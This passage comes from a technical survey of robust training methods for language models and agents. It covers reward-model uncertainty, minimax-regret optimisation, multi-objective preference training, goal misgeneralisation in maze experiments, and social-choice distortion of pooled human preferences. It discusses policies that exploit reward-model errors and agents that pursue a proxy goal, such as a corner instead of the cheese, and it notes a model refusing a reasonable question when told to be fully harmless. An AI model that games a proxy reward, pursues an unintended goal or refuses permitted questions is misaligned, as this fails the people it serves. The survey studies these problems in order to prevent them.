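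They suggest giving $\beta$ the same value as the weight on the KL penalty in ordinary training, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the KL weight limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, while $\beta$ reflects how wrong the reward model might be, so there's no strong reason for the two to be equal. The variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%.

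Their Bayesian derivation gives almost the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, so uncertainty *increases* the reward. This is because the derivation treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages that quantity instead of the reward. A designer who maximises expected reward minus the usual KL penalty would use the mean reward, by the earlier argument about average rewards. Pessimism therefore needs a justification beyond uncertainty itself, such as an expectation that optimisation will exploit the reward model's errors. The analysis is theoretical and includes no training experiment.

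### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Another approach still uses the average score but penalizes changes to a response's probability more heavily when its score is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, first show that reward models can be unstable. They trained ten on the same data with identical settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

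Their method weights the penalty for leaving the reference policy by the variance $\sigma^2$ of each response's score:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Banerjee and his co-authors give the solution as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta\sigma^2}$ and rescaled, but this can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimisation problem unchanged but changes the formula's result. For two answers with equal rewards and variances of 1 and 4, the formula gives more weight to the more certain answer if both rewards are 1, and to the less certain one if both are −1. The exact solution first subtracts a common constant from the rewards, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Their training algorithm avoids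 this error because it applies the penalty directly instead of using the formula.

In a simulation with three answers, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for a closely related version of the method, this chance is never higher than with ordinary optimisation. The theorem does not cover average performance, and they accept that the ordinary method may achieve a higher reward when the estimates are good.

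They then trained 80 policies with each method for each pairing of language model and reward model. The language models had up to 7 billion parameters. The variance-aware policies gave more consistent results. However, both the theorem and much of the experiment assume that errors average out. For the two larger language models, another AI system gave a range for each score, and they trained on a random point in that range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. This test therefore contained no errors that consistently favour the same bad responses, which are the errors that make over-optimisation most harmful.

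### Regret instead of value

Wang and colleagues argue that these methods are pessimistic about the wrong quantity. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), minimises the largest regret over a set of reward functions near the proxy. They compare it with standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which maximises the lowest value over the same set.

The set allows for users who want different things, so it contains probability distributions over reward functions. It includes every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the proxy is at most $\delta$ for each prompt. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Only the average reward affects a policy's expected value, so the set reduces to something much simpler. If a prompt has $n$ possible responses with proxy rewards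 $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_n$, the true average rewards $s_1,\dots,s_n$ can be any numbers that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^n |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

The ambiguity budget $\delta$ is the largest total error the proxy could have on one prompt. An opponent can put all of this error on one response or spread it over several.

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$. To make the policy regret not choosing response $i$, the opponent can raise that response's reward. Each unit of budget then adds 1 to the rival's value and $\pi_i$ to the policy's own value, so regret rises by $1-\pi_i$. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ adds only $\pi_j$, which can't exceed $1-\pi_i$. The opponent therefore does best by spending the whole budget on raising a single response, and the largest regret is

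$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The response it raises is the one with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which has a high proxy reward but a low probability. An opponent who attacks the policy's value instead lowers the reward of its most likely response, so the lowest value is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

The allocation theorem gives the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Number the responses from the highest proxy reward to the lowest, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Then, for some threshold $t^*$,

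$$\pi_i=\frac{(\hat r_i-t^*)_+}{\delta}\ \text{ for } i\ge2,\qquad \pi_1=1-\sum_{i\ge2}\pi_i.$$

Responses below the threshold get no probability, and the top response gets whatever the others leave. To find the threshold:

1. Find the level $t_0$ at which the rewards above it exceed it by a total of $\delta$, so that $\sum_i(\hat r_i-t_0)_+=\delta$.
2. Add up how far the responses above $t_0$ fall short of the top response, $\sum_{\hat r_i>t_0}(\hat r_1-\hat r_i)$. If the total is at most $\delta$, then $t^*=t_0$.
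3. Otherwise, raise the threshold until the total for the remaining responses is no more than $\delta$. Below that point, hedging would give up more proxy reward than it saves in regret.

### A worked example

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2. The first two responses exceed a threshold of 1.5 by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the budget. The second response is only 1 below the first, so the threshold stays at 1.5. The second response gets a probability of $0.5/2=0.25$, the third gets none and the first gets the remaining 0.75.

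| Probabilities | Proxy reward | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), point-optimisation | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0), minimax regret | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), worst-case value | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), equal chances | 1.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

With the minimax-regret policy, the regret is 0.75 whether the opponent raises the first response to 5 or the second to 4. The worst-case-value policy splits its probability equally between the first two responses, because the opponent would otherwise lower the value of the more likely one. This equal split ignores that the proxy scores the first one higher.

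The two rules respond differently as the budget grows.

| Budget $\delta$ | Minimax regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 20 | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

As the budget grows, minimax regret spreads probability gradually, always giving better-scored responses more. Worst-case value changes in jumps, first choosing the top response, then splitting probability equally among the top two, then the top three. With an enormous budget, both rules approach a random choice among all possible responses, which for a language model would be gibberish. The budget therefore can't simply reflect the largest error anyone can imagine.

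### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and his co-authors prove that minimax regret does at least as well as worst-case value if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. This is because minimax regret gives at least as much probability as worst-case value does to the best response, to the best two together, and so on down the list. If the true rewards in the example are 10, 9 and −50, minimax regret has an expected reward of 9.75 and worst-case value has 9.5.

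However, point-optimisation earns 10 in that case. If the ranking is right, the best policy is to choose the top response, and hedging can only lose reward. The theorem therefore shows that minimax regret loses less reward than worst-case value when hedging is unnecessary, but not which rule is better when hedging is needed. If the true rewards are 3, 4 and 0, so that the proxy has the first two in the wrong order, point-optimisation earns 3, minimax regret 3.25 and worst-case value 3.5.

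Another argument in the paper doesn't depend on the ranking. Suppose the chosen policy and its closest rival both give a poorly understood response 20% of the time. An error of 5 in that response's reward changes each policy's value by 1 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Worst-case value counts this shared error as a risk, whereas regret counts only the differences between policies. DRRO's guarantee can therefore be tighter than DRO's, although a looser guarantee doesn't prove that a method performs worse.

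Correct ranking may also not be enough for training to succeed. The theorem on ranking compares the optimal policies for the two problems, but training may stop well before it reaches either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that rank responses well but give similar scores to all those the language model is likely to produce. It proves that as the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this lower limit ten times higher. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with more widely spread scores sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

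### From the formula to a reward bonus

A language model has too many possible responses for developers to calculate the best probability for each one directly. Training instead adjusts the model a little at a time, and the regret rule then amounts to giving an extra reward of $\delta$ to the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$.

In the example, suppose the policy always gives the first response. The values of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ are 1, 2 and 0, so the second response gets the bonus of 2. Its reward rises from 2 to 4, more than the first response's 3, and training moves probability towards it. Once its probability passes 0.25, the first response gets the bonus instead, and training moves probability back. The policy settles at probabilities of 0.75 for the first response and 0.25 for the second, where their values of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ are equal. This method adds reward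 to promising responses that the policy rarely gives, whereas the ensemble rules subtract reward from doubtful ones.

In practice, training sees only a small sample of responses to each prompt, and the one that deserves the bonus may not be among them. Wang and colleagues therefore share the bonus out. Response $i$ gets $\delta\sigma_i$, where

$$\sigma_i=\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\eta}}.$$

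A low temperature $\eta$ gives nearly all the bonus to one response, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. They prove that this soft version changes the objective by at most $\eta\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses, but this limit is too loose to be reassuring for a language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, $\log n$ is about 1,500, while the rewards in their experiment differ by a few points.

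The algorithm departs from the exact theory in two further ways. The probability of any complete response is tiny, so the algorithm rescales the probabilities within each sampled group to sum to one, and rescales the budget to match. The best-performing version also increases the budget in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, because reward models tend to be less accurate on responses unlike those the original model produced. The extra computation is negligible, since training already calculates the response probabilities and rewards.

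### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, to respond to prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters. A second, larger reward model was the judge and never supplied rewards during training. The two reward models scored the same response higher in 85.7% of 5,000 pairs. The baselines included PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. None of the methods used a KL penalty.

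The table gives the highest improvement over the starting model that each method reached according to the judge, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
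| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The best regret method improved on GRPO by about 13%, even though GRPO had the higher proxy reward. The worst-case value rule did worse than no robust rule, which supports the argument that it is too pessimistic.

The evidence for regret itself is weaker than the best result suggests. The hard version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, is the most direct translation of the theory, and it did worse than both GRPO and PPO. Further tests showed that sharing the bonus and letting the budget grow each helped. The rule for worst-case value used a fixed budget, so the gap between it and the best regret method is partly due to the growing budget. The gap between 1.17 and 0.79 is probably a fairer measure of the difference between regret and value.

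The poor results for ensembles are also hard to interpret. Hahami and colleagues report that earlier studies, including Coste's, found that pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues built their ensembles from five small base models, while the other methods used the single stronger proxy, so the ensembles may have done worse because their members were weaker.

The judge should have been used only for evaluation, but it also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the proxy, so the proxy had learned from the same standard later used to evaluate it. The researchers recommend using a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. For the regret method, they tried 25 combinations of settings just for the version with a growing budget. Reporting the peak score also assumes that someone knows when to stop training. Developers with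 a judge reliable enough for all of this could train on its scores instead.

When Wang and his co-authors replaced the proxy with a larger one that agreed with the judge 95.2% of the time, the methods performed much more alike. For some developers, a better reward model may help more than a better decision rule. The choice is harder with human judges, because a reward model can agree with people on ordinary responses and still be wrong about the unusual ones that optimisation finds. The experiment doesn't show how regret would perform with human judges, or with language models hundreds of times larger.

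### Training for the worst-served preferences

The methods above treat the reward scores as uncertain. Developers may instead trust separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but not know how much weight to give each. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains one model to follow any weights a user states in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful".

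Training needs some mix of weights to practise on, and a fixed mix can leave the model poor at the difficult ones. Their method, MAESTRO, lets an opponent choose the mix:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\alpha\ \mathbb E_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot J(\pi_\theta,w)\big].$$

Here $w$ is a set of weights that sum to one, $J(\pi_\theta,w)$ is the list of the model's average scores when it is asked to follow those weights, and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution over such weights. In each round, the algorithm samples some weights, shifts the distribution towards those on which the model scores badly, and trains the model on weights from the new distribution. Using a distribution instead of a single worst case keeps training from jumping between extremes.

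The opponent uses each response's rank within its batch instead of its raw score, so that a quality with numerically larger scores doesn't dominate. The model itself still trains on the raw scores.

Lee and her co-authors tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each method's weighted score under the weights for which it performed worst, averaged over five random seeds.

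| Qualities | MAESTRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.760 | 0.407 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 1.084 | 0.665 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.282 | −0.184 |

The method did much better on the first two pairs and worse on the third, where the two scores are almost unrelated and there is little trade-off to learn. The results for fixed mixes explain part of its advantage. Of the three the researchers tried, the one concentrated on balanced weights was best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, so no single mix suited both pairs.

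All the scores came from reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead when the researchers rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training, while one competing method did far worse than before. This is better evidence than scores from one set of reward models, but it doesn't show that people would agree. When asked which animals someone could hunt for fun, the trained model listed several if told to be entirely helpful, added advice about laws and licences if told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and refused to answer if told to be entirely harmless. Better coverage of the weights can't correct a harmlessness score that rewards refusing reasonable questions.

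The user states the weights before the model answers, so the method doesn't address how to choose a policy when the weights are unknown. Its opponent also follows maximin rather than minimax regret. Suppose the model scores 0.5 on one set of weights, the highest score possible there, and 1.0 on another, where it could reach 2.0. The opponent concentrates on the first set, although only training on the second would help. A regret version would require the best achievable score for each set of weights. This could be estimated by training a separate model for each set, which took about 102 GPU-hours for eleven sets in the paper's comparison, while MAESTRO took 9.

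## Can regret-based training stop a system from learning the wrong goal?

A system can learn the wrong objective even when the designer's reward function is correct. Suppose a designer rewards a simulated mouse for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that has learned to go to the cheese, so the training rewards barely distinguish the two goals, much as the engine survey could not distinguish reward functions A and B. The designer knows the right goal but not whether the mouse has learned it.

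The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that the designer didn't intend. A mouse that blunders into walls in an unfamiliar maze has a different problem, a lack of competence, which is usually less worrying.

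*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains how an agent can remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal. It cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs robustly well in an environment must have learned how that environment works. The result takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the right one.

The goals that systems learn are often fairly consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a single score, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, and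 goals learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target.

### When two goals recommend different behaviour

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a different training objective can prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. It compares the true goal with a proxy goal, such as going to the corner. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than a chosen amount $C$.

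A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Goal misgeneralisation is a particular risk when distinguishing situations make up a tiny share $\alpha$ of training but a large share $\beta$ of deployment.

### Training for average reward

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training situations. In practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum, say within $\varepsilon$. If total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some policy $\pi$ is good enough to pass training, pursues the proxy perfectly, and does badly in use. With $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true goal,

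$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge V_{\text{train}}(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,\qquad V_{\text{use}}(\pi)<V_{\text{use}}(\pi^*)-\beta C.$$

Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other 99%, so its average loss in training is at most 0.01. If 90% of the mazes it later meets are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss rises above 0.72.

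The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goals are easier for the system to learn, and the theorem does not account for this.

### Training for minimax regret

Regret-based training adds an adversary, a second algorithm that chooses the training situations on which the system's regret is largest. The system trains on those, the adversary chooses again, and so on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced this kind of training.

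In the earlier examples, the minimax regret policy was a compromise between reward functions that favoured different policies. Here there is one reward function and many situations, and the system doesn't need to compromise if it can see which situation it is in. It can go to the cheese whether or not the cheese is in the corner. One policy can be optimal in every situation, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero.

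A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation. This implies the second theorem, that the policy's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of those situations, including the mix that occurs in use. If the adversary finds situations whose regret is only within $\eta$ of the true maximum, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

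The adversary searches for mazes with high regret, so it can work without being given the proxy goal. If one maze in a million is distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses less than 0.000001 on average, but its regret in that one maze could still be 0.8. Once the adversary has found the maze, it can use it repeatedly, so a rare mistake becomes a large part of training.

The comparison between the two theorems makes minimax regret look somewhat better than it should, because coming within 0.01 of the best average is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best result in every situation. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors also prove that the second condition is equivalent to being within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for every possible mix of situations. Minimax regret is therefore the right target for a designer who wants that much robustness, but the theorem doesn't show that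 training can reach it.

The guarantee is also weaker when the system can't see everything relevant. Suppose cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the task. The best a mouse can do is toss a coin, which has a regret of 0.5 whichever door is right. Its maximum regret is at least 0.5, so minimax regret doesn't reward it for reducing a regret of 0.4 in another maze, even one where it can see the cheese. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall this way. Its method, ReMiDi, continues improving the policy in other situations once maximum regret can't be reduced further.

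### Why maximin fails here

An adversary that minimized reward instead of maximizing regret could choose mazes where walls cut the cheese off completely. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the mouse learns nothing. Regret is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret would gain nothing by choosing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the low-reward adversary. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes that had the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

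### Estimating regret

To calculate regret, the adversary needs to know the best achievable reward in each situation, which is usually what training is meant to find. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes problems with two common estimates. One trains a rival policy and measures how much better it does, but if both policies fail in a difficult situation, the estimated regret is zero. The other trains a separate policy for each situation, which takes a lot of computation when learning requires many attempts.

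Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a cheaper estimate, which they call max-latest:

$$\text{estimated regret}=\text{highest reward ever achieved in this maze}-\text{current average reward}.$$

If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, both terms are zero and the adversary overlooks that maze. For comparison, they also used an exact calculation, which they call an oracle. In the cheese mazes, the oracle finds the shortest path to the cheese. In a more complicated task with keys and chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders for collecting them.

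### The experiments

The mouse moved around mazes of 13 by 13 squares, about a quarter of them walls. Distinguishing mazes made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mix, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The researchers compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomisation** draws mazes from the fixed mix and maximises average reward.
- **Prioritised level replay** stores up to 4,096 mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those.
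- **ACCEL** also makes edited copies of the stored mazes. In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, for example, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

There were three tasks. In "cheese in the corner", the proxy goal was to go to the corner. In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. In "keys and chests", the mouse earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. Distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it could use.

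| Task | Average-reward training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needed about 10% distinguishing mazes | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked below that |
| Cheese on a dish | Worked from about 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Needed about 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than average-reward training |

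ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three tasks, even when only 0.001% of the mazes were distinguishing. The other regret-based methods each failed once such mazes became rare enough. One reason is that an adversary can't replay a maze it has never drawn. With the published settings, a run of prioritised level replay on the cheese tasks draws roughly three million new mazes, so at 0.001% only about 30 would be distinguishing.

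The failures appear to be goal misgeneralisation rather than incompetence. The policies that failed still did well in ordinary mazes, and in distinguishing mazes they scored well on the proxy, for example by going to the dish instead of the cheese.

More training helped average-reward learning only a little. On the dish task, extending it from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps still left it less robust at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The task was hard partly because the researchers had made the dish more prominent by repeating its position six times in the mouse's input. When they gave the position only once, even average-reward training was fairly robust.

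### When the regret estimate fails

The keys-and-chests result shows how a poor estimate of regret can mislead the adversary. Suppose the mouse could open all three chests in a distinguishing maze, but has never opened more than one there and now averages 0.8. Ignoring the small discount for delay, its true regret is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, but the estimate is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In an ordinary maze, where it has once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5, so the adversary will prefer the ordinary maze.

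Abdel Sadek and his co-authors think something like this happened, because chests are scarce in distinguishing mazes and the mouse is unlikely to open many by chance. ACCEL's extra flexibility appears to have made the problem worse, since the method could fill its store with copies of the wrong mazes. The exact calculation solved the problem, but only because the researchers could already work out the best result in every maze. They treat it as a stand-in for better estimates that someone might develop.

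*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current estimates of regret are not yet good enough to identify the hardest rare situations or to train algorithms that generate them. It gives the example of a set of random mazes where only a few require a key, but those few may be the hardest to learn.

### What the designer has to supply

Regret-based training works only if the adversary can produce distinguishing situations. When the training mix contained none, the main version of ACCEL could not create any. A version that could move the cheese freely, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still filled its store with distinguishing mazes. The designer has to build a maze generator that can put the cheese away from the corner, but she doesn't have to know that the mouse might learn to go to the corner.

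The generator may not need to cover every case. In one experiment, the cheese in distinguishing mazes was always in a small region around the corner, yet some regret-based runs still produced policies that learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. But even with successful methods, some policies failed at a few of the 122 cheese positions tested in a single maze.

Writing a generator is much harder for a system that handles open-ended requests. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both environments and policies in a game between two opponents, which might widen the range of situations. A language model can also bring associations from earlier training that the generator's author hasn't considered. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in grid worlds containing objects that looked like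 goals but had no use. These objects systematically influenced the agent's behaviour, possibly because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The designer's reward must also be correct in the rare situations that the adversary selects. Suppose a fault in the simulator gives the highest reward for standing still in one maze in 100,000. That maze would barely affect average-reward training. But a mouse heading for the cheese would have high measured regret there, so a regret-seeking adversary would keep selecting the maze until the mouse stood still. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in those cases. The designer would then again have to choose a policy while several reward functions remain possible.

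Even a correct regret score may not identify the most harmful mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a system with the best possible one can't distinguish disappointing results from disastrous ones. Suppose the world is worth 50 if nobody deploys the system. In one situation, the system achieves 60 and the best policy would achieve 100, so its regret is 40 although it has done some good. In another, it achieves 20 and the best policy would achieve 55, so its regret is only 35 although it has done serious harm. An adversary that selects training situations for the highest regret would choose the first.

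They propose measuring harm against two other values: what happens without the system, and what would happen if events had no connection to people's preferences. If the first value is 50 and the second is 0, the system that achieves 20 has destroyed 60% of the difference. This measure matters most when training stops well short of its target. If the system can always choose to do nothing, a maximum regret close to zero would also rule out results much worse than doing nothing. However, none of the practical methods in the maze experiments reliably got that close.

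## What if the preferences belong to many people who disagree?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. If the annotators want different things, even unlimited honest comparisons pooled this way may not show which response would serve them best on average.

### The same win rates, different welfare

Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed or a short answer to a question. Each user's utility for an answer is a number from 0 to 1. Users choose between the answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a factor $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ makes choices less noisy. At $\beta=4.6$, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Here are two possible populations.

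| Population | Share of users | Utility of detailed answer | Utility of short answer | Chance of choosing detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.11 | 38% |
| **1, average** | | **0.20** | **0.09** | **50%** |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.11 | 0 | 62% |
| **2, average** | | **0.09** | **0.20** | **50%** |

In population 1, a fifth of users badly need the detail and the rest slightly prefer brevity, so the detailed answer has more than twice the average utility of the short one. In population 2, the reverse is true. A developer who asks each user once sees an even split in both populations.

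This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula is curved. A member of the minority has about nine times as much at stake as a member of the majority, but their choices are only about four times as far from 50%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that every formula linking utility to choice has this problem unless it is a straight line.

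Asking each user the same question twice wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because in both, 31% would choose the detailed answer twice and 31% the short answer twice. Asking a third time would distinguish them, because 24% of population 1 would choose the detailed answer all three times and only 19% the short one. But this works only if people decide afresh each time instead of repeating their earlier answer.

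A lopsided result is more informative. With two answers and $\beta=4.6$, an answer that wins more than about 62% of comparisons must have the higher average utility.

### What a pooled reward measures

When there are more than two responses, a single reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks them by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The score is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative:

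$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Here $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The best-fitting reward $r$ makes each response's predicted win rate against the alternatives equal its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with $r(y)$, so responses with higher rewards have higher Borda scores. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

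The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives people happened to see. Suppose response X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 55%, while Y beats Z in 90%. If all three are equally common, Y scores 0.60 and X scores 0.55. If Z makes up only 10% of the candidates and X and Y split the rest, X still scores 0.55 but Y falls to 0.50, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a batch of near-copies of Z could reverse the ranking of X and Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to clusters of similar responses, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

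Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion in terms of people instead of responses. They represent each user by a vector showing how much the user values each feature of a response. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled estimate points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' vectors. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the questions, where $p$ is the chance that the user picks a given option. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an undecided user and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure, the users with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

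In one of their examples, 70% of users value an option at 1 compared with the alternative, and the other 30% value it at $-M$. If $M=10$, the option's average value is $0.7-3=-2.3$. But the option wins 51% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is positive, and it stays positive however large $M$ gets.

### Distortion as a robust criterion

Since the win rates $P$ don't determine average utility, a designer can consider every population that would produce them. Let $\mathcal{U}(P)$ be the set of all such utility profiles, and let $W_u(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$ under profile $u$. This is a feasible set again, except that each member describes a whole population. The distortion of a policy is its worst ratio to the best available policy:

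$$\text{Dist}(\pi;P)=\sup_{u\in\mathcal{U}(P)}\frac{\max_{\pi'}W_u(\pi')}{W_u(\pi)}.$$

A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the best achievable average utility. Maximum regret is the largest difference, rather than the largest ratio, between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the chosen option, taken over the same profiles.

The two criteria are sensitive to different populations. Suppose the chatbot always gives the short answer, and the comparisons split evenly. Each row below describes a population that fits the data but would have been better served by the detailed answer.

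| Share who value only the detailed answer, at 1 | Others' utility for the short answer | Average, detailed | Average, short | Ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.200 | 0.087 | 2.30 | 0.113 |
| 41% | 0.365 | 0.411 | 0.215 | 1.92 | 0.197 |

The ratio is worst when almost nothing is at stake, while regret is worst in the last row, where two large groups both care. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 0.5 to every user's value for every answer would leave their choices and the regrets unchanged, but the ratio in the middle row would fall from 2.30 to 1.19. The ratio is convenient for comparing methods across problems with different stakes, but for a single decision, regret is closer to what a designer would want to know.

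### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply the ratio to training methods in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, users have utilities between 0 and 1 and compare randomly drawn pairs of responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same $\beta$ for every user. A method's distortion is its worst ratio over all populations as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Because $\beta$ is the same for everyone, consistent answers are treated as a sign of strong preferences, so a user who answers carelessly counts as caring less.

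If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

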